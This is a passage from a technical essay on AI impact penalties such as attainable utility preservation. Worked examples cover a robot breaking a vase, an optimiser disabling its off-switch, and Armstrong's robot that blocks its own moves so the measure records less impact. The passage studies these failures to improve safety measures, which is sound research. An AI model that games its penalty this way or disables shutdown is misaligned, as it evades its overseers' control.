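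Step 3 fails if a policy only has to be optimal from the starting state. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally good. One policy takes the left route, but would walk in circles if it ended up on the right. Another takes the right route and walks it properly. Both are optimal from the start, but their average is not, because it sometimes goes right and then walks in circles. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the set of optimal policies is not convex, and avoid the problem by working with occupancy measures, which record how often, with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state.

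That solution suits an own-policy rollout less well. The baseline branch may pass through states that the agent never visits, and the penalty depends on what the agent would do there. An occupancy measure doesn't specify this, so Mandal and colleagues assume that the agent acts at random in such states. For an impact penalty, it is therefore better to require the policy to be optimal in every state.

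A learning agent may not find a ratifiable policy even if one exists. Bell and colleagues show that if a standard value-based learner keeps exploring and its policy converges, that policy must be ratifiable. But they construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time, and a common type of learner almost surely never settles on it. In the vase world, the policy with p = 1/9 is unstable in the same way. If the robot becomes slightly more likely to break the vase, the penalty drops below 5 and breaking becomes worthwhile, while if it becomes slightly less likely, the penalty rises and the robot stops breaking it.

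### Which answer does the agent end up with?

Since both extremes are self-consistent, the outcome depends on how the agent computes its policy.

The simplest method freezes the penalty during each round. It computes D_π from the agent's previous policy, trains a new policy against that fixed penalty, and repeats. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In the vase world, the method reaches an answer in one round. The robot always breaks the vase if p starts above 1/9 and never breaks it if p starts below.

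Whether the agent ends up breaking the vase therefore depends on its starting policy. An untrained agent that chooses at random among five actions, one of which breaks the vase, starts at p = 0.2 and ends up breaking it. To protect the vase, the designer could start from a policy that takes only no-ops. The agent could then explore a little, because acting at random 20% of the time would break the vase on only 4% of steps, which still leaves the penalty at about 7.4. But the designer would need to start below the threshold for every kind of damage without knowing the thresholds.

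**Optimizing the policy and its penalty together.** Here the agent takes into account that changing its policy also changes the penalty. The expected discounted number of times the robot breaks the vase is p · W(p), so a policy is worth

J(p) = p · W(p) · (5 − W(p))

This is 4 if the robot always breaks the vase and 0 if it never does, so the robot breaks it. The value dips below zero in between, reaching a minimum of −0.69 at p = 1/27. A method that improves the policy in small steps would therefore protect the vase only if it started with p below 1/27. This threshold is a third of the one for a frozen penalty, because raising p now reduces the penalty for each break as well as earning the reward more often.

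Joint optimization can also select a policy that isn't self-consistent. Suppose that breaking the vase earns a reward of 5 at the first step and nothing afterwards. After the first step, the robot has no reason to break the vase, so any self-consistent policy leaves it alone from then on. The penalty for breaking it at the first step is then 10, which is more than the reward, so the only self-consistent policy never breaks it. But a robot that optimizes jointly can adopt the plan "break the vase now, and if it is still intact, break it at the next step". This plan lowers the penalty for the first step to 1, for a total of 4. Including the second half of the plan doesn't reduce the robot's total, because the robot never has to carry it out.

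Newcomb's problem, which gives Bell and colleagues' environments their name, has the same structure. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. People who predictably take only the closed box get far more money. But once the prediction is made, taking both boxes always gains you another $1,000, so only taking both is ratifiable. In the vase example, the robot's plan for the next step corresponds to the prediction.

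**Backward induction.** A third method gives the task a last step and works backwards from it. If the rollout also ends there, the penalty for breaking the vase at the last step is 1, because the baseline branch contains only one more step with an intact vase. The robot gains 4 by breaking it. One step earlier, if the robot waited, it would break the vase at the next opportunity, so the penalty is again 1. Breaking the vase now is worth 4, while waiting is worth 0.9 · 4 = 3.6. The same comparison holds at every earlier step, so the robot breaks the vase immediately, however long the task lasts.

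This result depends on how the rollout ends. If the designer lets it continue with no-ops after the last step, the penalty at that step is 10 and the robot leaves the vase alone. One step earlier, the robot therefore expects the vase to survive, so the penalty is again 10. The same holds at every earlier step, so the robot always leaves the vase alone. The assumption about how the rollout ends matters just as much in a longer task.

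Cutting off a no-op rollout at the last step also causes a problem, but a smaller one. The penalty falls below 5 during the last six steps, and the robot waits until the last one to break the vase. With own-policy rollouts, the robot's expected behaviour at the end also lowers the penalty at every earlier step.

### Resuming the policy in only one branch

Lindner and colleagues propose resuming the agent's policy only in the actual branch. Breaking the vase then has a penalty of 10 whatever the robot plans, but pausing also has a penalty, as it did for the robot near the button. If the robot plans to break the vase right after the pause, the actual branch is worth 1 and the baseline branch is worth 10, so each pause has a penalty of 9.

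If the penalty is frozen at that plan, the robot loses 5 by breaking the vase (a reward of 5 minus a penalty of 10), but would lose 9 at every step, or 90 in total, by leaving it alone. Always breaking the vase is therefore self-consistent, even though the robot could avoid every penalty by switching to never breaking it. Training against a frozen penalty can't lead the robot to switch, because the penalty for pausing disappears only after the policy has changed.

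Krakovna, writing as Vika, suggested a single penalty at the start of the episode. If the designer freezes it at the previous policy, no action can change it, so the robot takes the 5.

| Where the comparison uses the agent's policy | Self-consistent values of p | Training against a frozen penalty | Joint optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither branch | 0 | never breaks | never breaks |
| In both branches | 0, 1/9, 1 | breaks if p starts above 1/9 | breaks (4 against 0) |
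| In the actual branch, at every step | 0, 1/171, 1 | breaks if p starts above 1/171 | never breaks (0 against −5) |
| In the actual branch, once at the start | 1 | always breaks | never breaks (0 against −4) |

Joint optimization protects the vase as long as the baseline branch contains only no-ops, because the robot can then lower its penalty only by making its own future more like inaction. When the baseline branch contains the robot's policy, the robot can also lower the penalty by making the baseline worse.

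Standard reinforcement learning algorithms don't optimize jointly, because they treat the reward for each action as given. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. For an impact penalty, that would help with the comparisons in the last two rows but worsen the one in the second row.

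### Stable and optimal policies in performative reinforcement learning

Mandal and colleagues study environments that change in response to the policy an agent deploys. For example, a recommender system changes its users' habits, and the changed habits affect which recommendations work. They distinguish a performatively stable policy, which is optimal in the environment it brings about, from a performatively optimal policy, which earns the most of any policy once the environment has responded to it.

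Their example has one state and two actions. If the agent takes action a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 0.5 − εθ and b gives 0.5 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.2, always taking b is stable and earns 0.5 per step. Taking a with probability 0.25 earns an average of 0.525, but that policy isn't stable. Under it, b gives 0.55 and a only 0.45, so an agent that treated these rewards as fixed would go back to always taking b.

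The definitions carry over directly. If the reward is R − λ·D_π, a self-consistent policy is a performatively stable policy that is also optimal from every state. Joint optimization looks for the performatively optimal policy. Freezing the penalty is what Mandal and colleagues call repeated retraining.

They prove that repeated retraining converges if the designer adds a strong enough regularizer, a term that discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions. The required weight grows with 1/(1−γ)⁴ and with how sharply the rewards respond to the policy. For the vase world, their condition gives a weight of 960,000, which would swamp both the penalty and the task's only reward, 5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their grid world a weight of 1 was enough when the environment responded smoothly. In any case, the difficulty with the vase is that retraining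 converges quickly to an answer the designer doesn't want.

The analogy fails on the question of which policy is better. In performative reinforcement learning, the environment actually changes, so a higher value means that the agent does better. Researchers in the field therefore regard stable policies as a compromise. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods all aimed for stable policies, and present the first algorithm that reaches the performatively optimal one in polynomial time, given a strong enough regularizer. With an own-policy rollout, the vase is worth the same to its owner whatever the robot plans, and only the penalty changes. A better optimizer would more reliably find the policy that breaks the vase and gets a penalty of 1.

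### Personal equilibrium

Economists studying disappointment found the same loop. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, assume that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Since people can partly predict their own behaviour, their expectations depend on their plans. A plan is a personal equilibrium if a person who expects to follow it does best by following it.

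In one of their examples, a shopper values a pair of shoes at $1. Suppose that she feels losses three times as strongly as gains, that a gain of $1 adds 1 to her utility on top of the dollar itself, and that the shoes cost $1.50. If she expected to buy them, buying gives −0.5. Not buying gives a gain of 1.5 for the money she keeps and a loss of 3 for the missing shoes, or −1.5, so she buys. If she expected not to buy, not buying gives 0 and buying gives −4, so she doesn't buy. Both plans are personal equilibria. In a third, unstable equilibrium, she buys with probability 0.8, much like the robot that breaks the vase with probability 1/9.

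Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people choose the equilibrium with the highest expected utility, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. Here the shopper plans not to buy, since that gives her an expected utility of 0 rather than −0.5. They prove that under this rule, when nothing is uncertain, people make the same choices as they would if they felt no gains or losses. Someone who can choose her expectations picks the best outcome and then expects it, so she feels no loss when it happens.

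This is a problem for own-policy rollouts, because a robot that picks the self-consistent policy with the highest value breaks the vase, as it would with no penalty. The comparison with its own plans barely affects its behaviour. The remaining penalty of 1 comes from the pause, which makes the robot compare the outcome with a version of its plan that starts one step late. The shop example has no such pause, so the shopper compares the outcome with her plan itself.

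Choosing the preferred equilibrium makes sense for the shopper because the gains and losses are her own feelings, so a plan that spares her a loss makes her better off. The robot's penalty stands for harm to other people, who don't benefit when the robot finds a plan that makes the harm look small. The shopper's expectations also formed before the decision and can't change at the counter, so they are more like a frozen penalty than one recomputed from the robot's current policy.

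### One player for each moment

In ordinary control problems, a plan that is optimal today remains optimal tomorrow. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, study problems in which this isn't true, such as an investor's trade-off between the mean and variance of future wealth. *A constructive approach to existence of equilibria in time-inconsistent stochastic control problems* describes two common ways to handle these problems. The decision-maker can work out the best plan at the start and stick to it, or look for an equilibrium.

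Björk and colleagues define the equilibrium through a game with one player for each moment, where Player t chooses only the action at time t. A rule is an equilibrium if following it is best for each player when all later players follow it too. This definition works in discrete time, but in continuous time the action at a single instant has no effect on the outcome. They therefore let a player deviate for a short interval and then shrink the interval to zero.

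Of the three theories, this one describes own-policy rollouts most closely. In the vase world, Player t decides whether to break the vase at step t. The penalty depends on what later players would do with an intact vase, so Player t has to take those choices as given, as the definition of a self-consistent policy requires. Joint optimization corresponds to making a plan at the start and sticking to it.

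When breaking the vase is rewarded only at the first step, the players' interests diverge. The first player would like the second to be ready to break the vase, because that lowers the first player's penalty from 10 to 1. The second player would gain nothing by breaking it and would incur a penalty, so the first has a motive to bind the second in advance. If the players can't bind each other, the vase stays intact in equilibrium. Backward induction finds this equilibrium whenever the task lasts at least seven steps, even if the rollout stops at the task's last step. In a shorter task, the baseline branch contains too few steps with an intact vase to raise the penalty above 5.

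With finitely many steps, states and actions, backward induction always produces an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. Existence is hard to prove when there are infinitely many states and actions. Bayraktar and Han (2023), in *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time*, say that Björk and Murgoci (2014) left existence in finite-horizon problems open, and give conditions under which an equilibrium without randomization exists. Without a fixed last step, backward induction has nowhere to start, so the existence argument for stationary policies needs Kakutani's theorem and randomized policies.

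Björk and colleagues note that a problem may have several equilibria, and their definition doesn't select one. Their reward functional also depends only on how the world develops from its present state under the rule that the players follow. An impact measure with an own-policy rollout depends as well on how the world would develop from a second state, the one after a no-op. For example, the robot that always breaks the vase at the first step never sees an intact vase at the second, but its penalty is 1 or 10 depending on what it would do with one.

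## Should the imagined optimiser pay the penalty too?

AUP doesn't need a self-consistent policy, because its scores don't depend on what the agent will actually do. It scores each state by what an imagined optimiser could achieve there if it pursued only one auxiliary reward. The real agent is subject to an impact penalty but the optimiser isn't, so AUP counts options that the penalty might deter the agent from using.

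This mismatch causes the failure on the off-switch task. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post in Turner's series on impact measures, explains that the optimiser very often disables the switch right after the pause. Turner and colleagues solve this with no-op rollouts, but a commenter thought it more natural to penalise the optimiser for its impact as well. The comparison would then be between "disable the switch, then pursue the goal with low impact" and "wait, then pursue the goal with low impact". Turner replied that the idea had been intriguing since AUP came out and was probably worth an experiment, but that it would need more computation and might make the agent less competitive.

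### The nested penalty

A commenter called Gurkenglas made the same suggestion in 2020 under Armstrong's post on subagents. When Armstrong asked for equations or examples, Gurkenglas asked why not subtract ωD from every reward "in a fixpointy way", where D is the impact penalty and ω is its weight. Armstrong replied that he didn't understand this at all.

One way to write the suggestion, for n auxiliary rewards, is

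Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) − ω · D(s, a) + γ · E[ max over b of Qᵢ(s⁺, b) ]

D(s, a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each optimiser now maximises its auxiliary reward minus the penalty, so the penalty and the Q-functions are defined in terms of each other. A "fixpointy" answer is a set of Q-functions that satisfies both definitions.

This loop differs from the one in own-policy rollouts because neither equation contains the agent's task reward or its policy π. If the equations have only one solution, the penalty for an action doesn't depend on what the real agent plans to do.

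### When does a solution exist?

The forum discussion doesn't cover when these equations have a solution. The two conditions below are original derivations, not published results. Both are sufficient but not always necessary.

**If the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, a solution exists whenever ω < 1.** Start with a guess for the value of every state under every auxiliary reward, between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Let gᵢ be the amount by which action a beats the no-op for reward i before any penalty. The no-op itself has no penalty, so the penalty for a must satisfy

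D = (1/n) · Σᵢ |gᵢ − ωD|

If D changes by some amount, the right-hand side changes by at most ω times that amount. When ω is below 1, exactly one D satisfies the equation, and it varies continuously with the guess.

These penalties determine a new value for each state. The new values can't exceed 1/(1−γ), because the penalty only subtracts, and they can't be negative, because the optimiser can always take a no-op without a penalty. The calculation therefore maps any guess in this range to a guess in the same range. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is a solution.

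In the vase example, the penalty grows without bound as ω approaches 1. With the same numbers as before, breaking the vase lowers the optimiser's value by 10 before any penalty. Subtracting a penalty makes breaking it even worse relative to the no-op, which raises the penalty again. The equation becomes D = 10 + ωD, so D = 10/(1−ω). This is 20 for ω = 0.5 and 100 for ω = 0.9, and there is no solution at ω = 1.

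Nesting weakens the penalty on gains, which is the part that deters agents from avoiding shutdown. With a single auxiliary reward and ω below 1, an action that gains g has a penalty of g/(1+ω), because subtracting the penalty brings the action closer to the no-op. At ω = 0.5, a gain of 10 gives a penalty of only 6.7, while a loss of 10 gives 20.

**If 2ω/(1−γ) < 1, the solution is unique and iteration finds it.** The iteration starts with D = 0, finds the best policy for each auxiliary reward and calculates the penalties, as ordinary AUP does. It then subtracts ωD from the auxiliary rewards and repeats. If two versions of D differ by at most ε, the rewards differ by at most ωε and the Q-functions by at most ωε/(1−γ). The new penalty compares two Q-values, so it differs by at most 2ωε/(1−γ). This is less than ε under the condition above, so the error shrinks in every round, whatever the starting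 point.

With γ = 0.9 this requires ω < 0.05, and with the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues use, ω < 0.002. AUP also divides by Scale(s). If the designer computes the scale from the unpenalised Q-functions, ω equals λ divided by the average value of a no-op. That average is at most 1/(1−γ), so ω is at least λ(1−γ), and the condition can hold only if λ < 0.5. Convergence is therefore not guaranteed at the default λ of 0.67, though the iteration may still converge.

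### Two rounds in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor, two steps from a button. It can step towards the button or wait. The auxiliary reward is 1 for the step that first presses the button and 0 for every other step. Let γ be 0.9 and ω be 0.04.

| Round | Value two steps away | Value one step away | Penalty for stepping from two away | Penalty for pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AUP | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
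| 1 | 0.8928 | 0.996 | 0.08928 | 0.0996 |
| 2 | 0.892843 | 0.996016 | 0.089284 | 0.099602 |

In the first round, pressing the button is worth 1 − 0.04 · 0.1 = 0.996. Waiting one step before pressing it is worth 0.9 · 0.996 = 0.8964, so the new penalty for pressing is 0.0996. From two steps away, stepping forward is worth 0.9 · 0.996 − 0.04 · 0.09 = 0.8928.

After two rounds, the numbers match the exact solution to six decimal places. The general argument guarantees only that the error shrinks by a fifth per round, so the condition is very conservative here. But nesting changes the penalties by less than 1%, which is hardly worth the extra computation. Each round requires solving all the auxiliary problems again, and the designer can no longer learn one auxiliary Q-function without the others, because D averages over all of them.

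### Would nesting fix the off-switch task?

In the earlier off-switch example, the reward is 1 for each step the robot is on. With γ = 0.9, disabling the switch at the second step is worth 10 to an unpenalised optimiser, and waiting is worth 1. The gain of 9 leads to a nested penalty of 9/(1+ω). Subtracting ω times that penalty from the gain leaves 9/(1+ω), which is positive, so the optimiser still disables the switch for any ω below 1.

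The penalty can't remove the whole advantage, because it measures the advantage that remains after the optimiser is penalised. If no advantage remained, the penalty would be zero and could not have removed any.

Nesting makes waiting at the first step less attractive, because the optimiser expects to be penalised for disabling the switch later. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is 8.1 · ω/(1+ω)².

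| Comparison | Penalty for disabling the switch at the first step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary one-step AUP | 0 |
| Nested, ω = 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Nested, ω = 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Nested, ω just below 1 | 2.03 |
| No-op rollout that includes the shutdown | 8.1 |

So nesting recovers at most a quarter of the penalty that a no-op rollout gives. The same figures hold for many auxiliary rewards if they all gain equally from keeping the robot on.

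When ω is above 1, the equations can have more than one solution. With ω = 2, the penalty for disabling the switch at the second step can be 3 or 9. A penalty of 9 is consistent because disabling is then worth 10 − 18 = −8, which is 9 less than waiting. With that penalty, the optimiser accepts shutdown, as the designer wants. But at the same ω, breaking the vase has no consistent penalty.

There is also a reason to leave the optimiser unpenalised. In the 2022 model of side effects that Turner co-wrote, the auxiliary-optimal policy represents an agent whose designers have just given it the right goal. Such an agent would no longer need a penalty to protect against a wrong goal.

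### Using the agent's own reward

Turner gave a different answer in a follow-up post in February 2020 about agents far more capable than people. Such an agent might gain a great deal of power without changing the auxiliary values. For example, it could build a machine that restrains it whenever it pursues the auxiliary reward but leaves it free to pursue its task. Turner's fix was to use the task reward R as the only auxiliary reward. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* raised the same idea by asking what happens if an agent maximises a utility function while penalising itself for becoming more able to maximise it.

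The obvious objection is the mismatch again. The agent maximises R minus a penalty, so it might become better at that while its ability to maximise R alone stays the same. Turner answered with the inequality

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s) for every state s

where V_R is the most task reward that any policy could collect from s, and V_AUP is the most that any policy could collect after penalties. The inequality holds because the penalty is never negative, so no policy can score more with it than without it. Turner inferred that a designer can keep V_AUP down by keeping V_R down. The measure then needs only the unpenalised optimiser, and there is no nested equation to solve.

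But an upper limit doesn't prevent growth below it. Suppose V_R is 10 and the agent can achieve 2 after penalties. If it finds a way to avoid all later penalties, V_AUP can rise from 2 to 10 while V_R stays at 10, and the measure detects no change. Turner acknowledged in a footnote that V_AUP could still rise as far as V_R, but didn't consider this a big problem.

The post revises the penalty several times and ends with

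λ · max( E[V_R(state after a)] − E[V_R(state after ∅)], 0 ) / ( V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅) )

The baseline is still a single no-op. The comparison leaves out the agent's immediate reward, because otherwise the agent would be penalised for doing its task. It counts only increases, so the agent can use up an opportunity without a penalty. The denominator is what the agent would lose by pausing for a step, and if that is zero, the agent pauses. Turner chose this denominator so that the penalty wouldn't vanish when an already powerful agent makes a small further gain.

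Turner tried this version on the off-switch task. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas a basic AUP agent disabled it at values up to 1. However, Turner noted that the penalty came from following the best policy for the task on the way to the goal.

The corridor shows why that is a problem. Suppose the robot's task is to press the button, for a reward of 1, and it starts five steps away. A step forward raises V_R from 0.656 to 0.729, while a no-op leaves it at 0.656. The difference is 0.073 and the denominator is 0.656 − 0.590 = 0.066, so the penalty is about 1.11λ. The robot incurs this penalty on each of the first four steps, even though it is only walking. With discounting, the total is 3.82λ, so the robot sets off only if λ is below 0.17. If it starts 20 steps away, λ has to be below 0.014.

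Krakovna raised this concern in the comments. She expected the agent to either do nothing or optimise its reward as usual, depending on λ. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described the variant as an instruction to optimise for R but not for long-term R.

Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month without adding production capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah replied that this makes sense only because the manager is told what is forbidden. He was unsure whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy another factory or make the workers stay longer.

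Krakovna's more basic objection was that the task reward is usually a poor guide to what people want, since otherwise nobody would need an impact measure. Random auxiliary rewards have some chance of registering damage to things the designer forgot. Her example was an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, the own-reward penalty doesn't count it, yet it would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks.

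Turner agreed that the variant was unsuitable for ordinary side effects, and said that it was meant for superintelligent agents, where the main danger is that they seek power. But the catastrophe in the virus example involves no power-seeking. About a year later, Turner wrote that penalising an agent for gains in its own reward was worse than penalising average gains across auxiliary rewards, and that it was a mistake for the final formula to penalise the agent for moving towards its objective.

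An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change what V_R measures. Armstrong raised this objection with Turner privately, and using the task reward also leaves it open.

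## Can an agent lower its penalty by changing what it could do later?

AUP and RR score a state by the best the agent could do from it, which is why the robot with jammed steering could approach the button without a penalty. Its steering jammed by accident, but an agent that plans ahead might jam its own steering to lower its penalty.

### A robot that blocks itself

Stuart Armstrong worked through such a case in a 2020 post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. A robot in a grid world can move in four directions or take a no-op. It gets a task reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is p, given the first time it stands on a red button. From d steps away, a robot that headed straight for the red button would get a discounted reward of pγᵈ, so each move that changes the distance changes this value and incurs a penalty.

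The blue button is eight steps from the robot. The straight path there starts and ends seven steps from the red button, passing within three steps of it on the way. The robot can also take a 46-step detour, which goes up to 30 steps from the red button.

Armstrong adds up the penalties along each path. As the robot approaches the red button, the sum is p(γ⁶ − γ⁷) + p(γ⁵ − γ⁶) and so on, and everything cancels except p(γ³ − γ⁷). Moving away again costs the same amount. The two paths are therefore worth

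Straight path: rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷)

Detour: rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰)

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next n turns, as a free action. The red button lies south of the path. To press it, a blocked robot would have to go to the square above it, wait for the block to end and then take three steps south, which takes n + 3 turns in all. Choosing the block therefore incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). After that, the robot can walk the straight path without any further penalty, because it would have to wait for the same moment to go south whether it had just moved or paused. The total is

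Straight path with a block: rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³)

With γ = 0.9, r = 2p and n = 31, the straight path is worth about 0.36p, the detour −0.86p, and the straight path with a block 0.41p, so the robot does best by blocking itself. At γ = 0.95, the straight path is worth 1.01p without the block and 0.80p with it, so the robot does not block itself.

This reversal results from the length of the block. Comparing the two formulas shows that the agent benefits from the block whenever γⁿ > 3γ⁴ − 2, for any r and p. At γ = 0.95, this holds for n up to 15. Armstrong assumes n is above 30, but his distances imply that 12 turns are enough to remove every later penalty: eight to reach the blue button, plus the four it would take to walk back to the square above the red one. For n = 12 and x = γ⁴, the condition becomes (1 − x)²(x + 2) > 0, which holds for every γ below 1.

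Armstrong also discounts the reward but not the penalties. AUP subtracts the penalty from the reward at each step, so later penalties should be discounted too. This reduces the penalty for the straight path, where the penalties are spread over eight steps, but not for the block, where the whole penalty comes at the start. The table gives the totals for r = 2p, in units of p.

| Plan | γ = 0.9, Armstrong's sum | γ = 0.9, penalties discounted | γ = 0.95, Armstrong's sum | γ = 0.95, penalties discounted |
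|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Detour | −0.86 | −0.22 | −0.78 | −0.20 |
| Straight path, 31-turn block | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Straight path, 12-turn block | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The 31-turn block beats the plain straight path in only one of the four columns, while the 12-turn block beats it in all of them.

The result also depends on which changes the measure counts. With γ = 0.9 and Armstrong's way of summing, if the measure counts only gains in ability, the robot is not penalized for blocking itself and gets 0.86p instead of 0.61p. If the measure counts only losses, as RR does, the robot gets 0.61p on the straight path and 0.59p with the 12-turn block, so it has no reason to block itself. The incentive to self-block here comes from the penalty on gains, which AUP includes to stop agents from resisting shutdown.

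### Turner's technical objections

Turner thought the post identified a key problem in impact measurement. He raised two technical points in the comments but said neither affected the conclusion. He asked why the absolute values in the penalties cancel, and Armstrong answered that γⁿ is always larger than γⁿ⁺¹, so the absolute value signs are unnecessary.

Armstrong had also written in a footnote that an inaction rollout of length l would simply multiply the penalty by γˡ. Turner replied that a rollout compares the best the agent could do after waiting in each branch, which adds no extra discount.

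This matters more than Turner suggested. Under his definition, a rollout doesn't change the penalties for an unblocked robot, because waiting leaves it just as far from the red button. But waiting uses up a block, so a 31-turn block expires in both branches before the measure compares them if the rollout lasts at least 31 turns. Choosing the block then adds no penalty and hides nothing from the measure, so the robot gets 0.36p whether or not it chooses the block.

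A permanent block lasts through a rollout of any length. It lowers the robot's return by pγ⁷. At γ = 0.9 this leaves 0.38p, slightly more than the 0.36p from the plain straight path. At γ = 0.95 it leaves 0.63p, compared with 1.01p from the straight path. Long rollouts therefore remove the incentive for temporary restrictions but not always for permanent ones.

### Giving up moves it would never have made

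Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to constrain its later choices. Under the usual definition, given in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024), preferences are time-inconsistent if the best action for some future situation depends on when the agent makes the plan.

An agent that is inconsistent in the usual sense often has a reason to restrict itself. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) says that such an agent cannot automatically trust its future self to carry out its plans. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes somebody who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, would rather spend the money on one more indulgence. She can protect her plan by signing up for automatic deposits. Similarly, Odysseus had his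 companions tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his mind.

Armstrong's robot has consistent preferences by the usual definition. It has no interest in going south at the start, and will have none when it reaches the square above the red button, so it can trust its future self. It still gives up moves it would never have made, because the penalty depends on whether it could make them.

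Armstrong worries about time inconsistency because it can turn an agent into a money pump, from which others can extract reward while giving nothing back. In the encyclopedia's example, a man prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He pays a dollar for each of three trades and ends up with the computer he started with. Unlike the man, the robot gets something in return. At γ = 0.9 it would give up as much as 0.23p for the 12-turn block, which lowers its penalty. The designer loses, because the measured impact falls from 0.50p to 0.27p even though the robot walks past the red button on the same squares as before.

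A closer parallel comes from economics. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) models a physician who expects to be criticized afterward in proportion to the gap between her treatment's result and the best result any available treatment would have given. A number K sets the weight of the criticism.

A physician's patients are equally likely to be type 1 or type 2, and a test gives her 60% confidence in one type or the other. An established treatment is worth 10 for type 1 and 1 for type 2, and a standard treatment is worth 5 for type 1 and 6 for type 2. With these two options, her expected value is 6 − 2K, where K is the weight she puts on regret, the amount by which a patient does worse than under the best available treatment for their type. Adding an experimental treatment worth 14 for type 1 and −2.5 for type 2 would change her expected value to 6.5 − 3.5K. Her patients would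 do better on average, but if K is above 1/3, she prefers not to have the option because the added regret outweighs that gain.

That physician would use the experimental treatment if she had it. To match the robot's case, suppose instead that the treatment were worth 12 and −10. She would never choose it at 60% confidence, but in hindsight it would have been best for every type 1 patient. Her expected value would therefore fall to 6 − 3K, and she would want the treatment off the list however mild the criticism.

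In Cheung and Wang's model, criticism affects which options the physician wants to have, but not what she chooses from a given list. An impact penalty affects both, so a restriction can undo the penalty's deterrent effect. If r = p and γ = 0.9, the straight path is worth −0.07p, so an unblocked robot stays at home. With the 12-turn block, the same path is worth 0.16p, so the robot blocks itself and goes.

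### What causes the incentive

In a comment on Krakovna's post about baselines, Armstrong presented his example as a fault of the stepwise baseline. Turner pointed out that other baselines could have the same effect, and Armstrong's post covers them too. The starting-state and inaction baselines both compare the robot with one that stays seven steps from the red button. At γ = 0.9, the penalties for the straight path add up to 0.94p, more than the task reward's value of 0.86p, so the robot stays at home. If it could restrict itself so that the red button was always exactly seven turns away, it would incur no penalty and collect the full 0.86p.

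In a follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong looked for the cause. He wrote the penalty as a function

f(μ, A, sₜ, s′ₜ)

where μ is the environment, A is the set of actions available to the agent, and sₜ and s′ₜ are the actual and baseline states. Under the stepwise baseline, s′ₜ depends only on the previous state. If f doesn't depend on A, the penalty is an ordinary reward function of two successive states, and the agent gains nothing by shrinking A. But AUP's attainable values are maxima over the actions in A, so shrinking A changes the penalty. Armstrong concluded that the cause is this optimisation over the agent's possible policies, and that resetting the baseline at each step is not to blame. The same reasoning applies to Turner's variant that uses the task reward, since V_R is also a maximum over the agent's actions.

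By this criterion, a measure can avoid the problem if its penalty doesn't depend on what the agent could do. One proposal, called twenty billion questions, compares the expected values of a very large number of variables in the actual and baseline states. An agent can't lower that penalty by giving up moves it would never make. However, the measure doesn't detect power to change those variables that an agent has gained but not used.

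Rohin Shah replied to the original example by arguing that AUP produces an ordinary reward function, and that agents with such rewards are normally time-consistent. The example seems to be an exception only because the block is outside the model of the environment. If the designer includes the block in the model, the state has to record whether the robot is blocked, and the penalty depends on that state as it does on any other. Shah added that, intuitively, nobody wants a penalty that depends on whether the agent has restricted its actions.

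Armstrong's follow-up makes the same translation by giving each state a twin in which moving south has the same effect as a no-op. The set of actions never changes, and the agent is technically time-consistent. But it still puts itself in a twin state, where it can't go south. Armstrong concluded that maximising a reward isn't enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

The two agree about what the robot does. The penalty isn't circular once the state includes the restriction, as with the jammed steering. With that larger state, the world has an optimal policy, but in Armstrong's example that policy starts with the robot blocking itself.

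A theorem about self-modification helps explain what goes wrong. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose every action also selects the policy they will follow next. It proves that if such an agent foresees how a modification will change its behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function, every policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good, by that function, as those of its original policy.

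The proof assumes that utility depends on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, but not on its modifications. A penalty based on the agent's remaining options violates this assumption. The blocked robot walks over the same squares and sees the same things as the unblocked one, yet gets a different penalty.

Everitt and colleagues mention that a designer could make the utility function punish self-modification, but say it may be hard to do this without also deterring useful changes. AUP already penalises the robot for choosing the block, but in the example that penalty is smaller than the ones the robot avoids.

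### Ignoring the restriction

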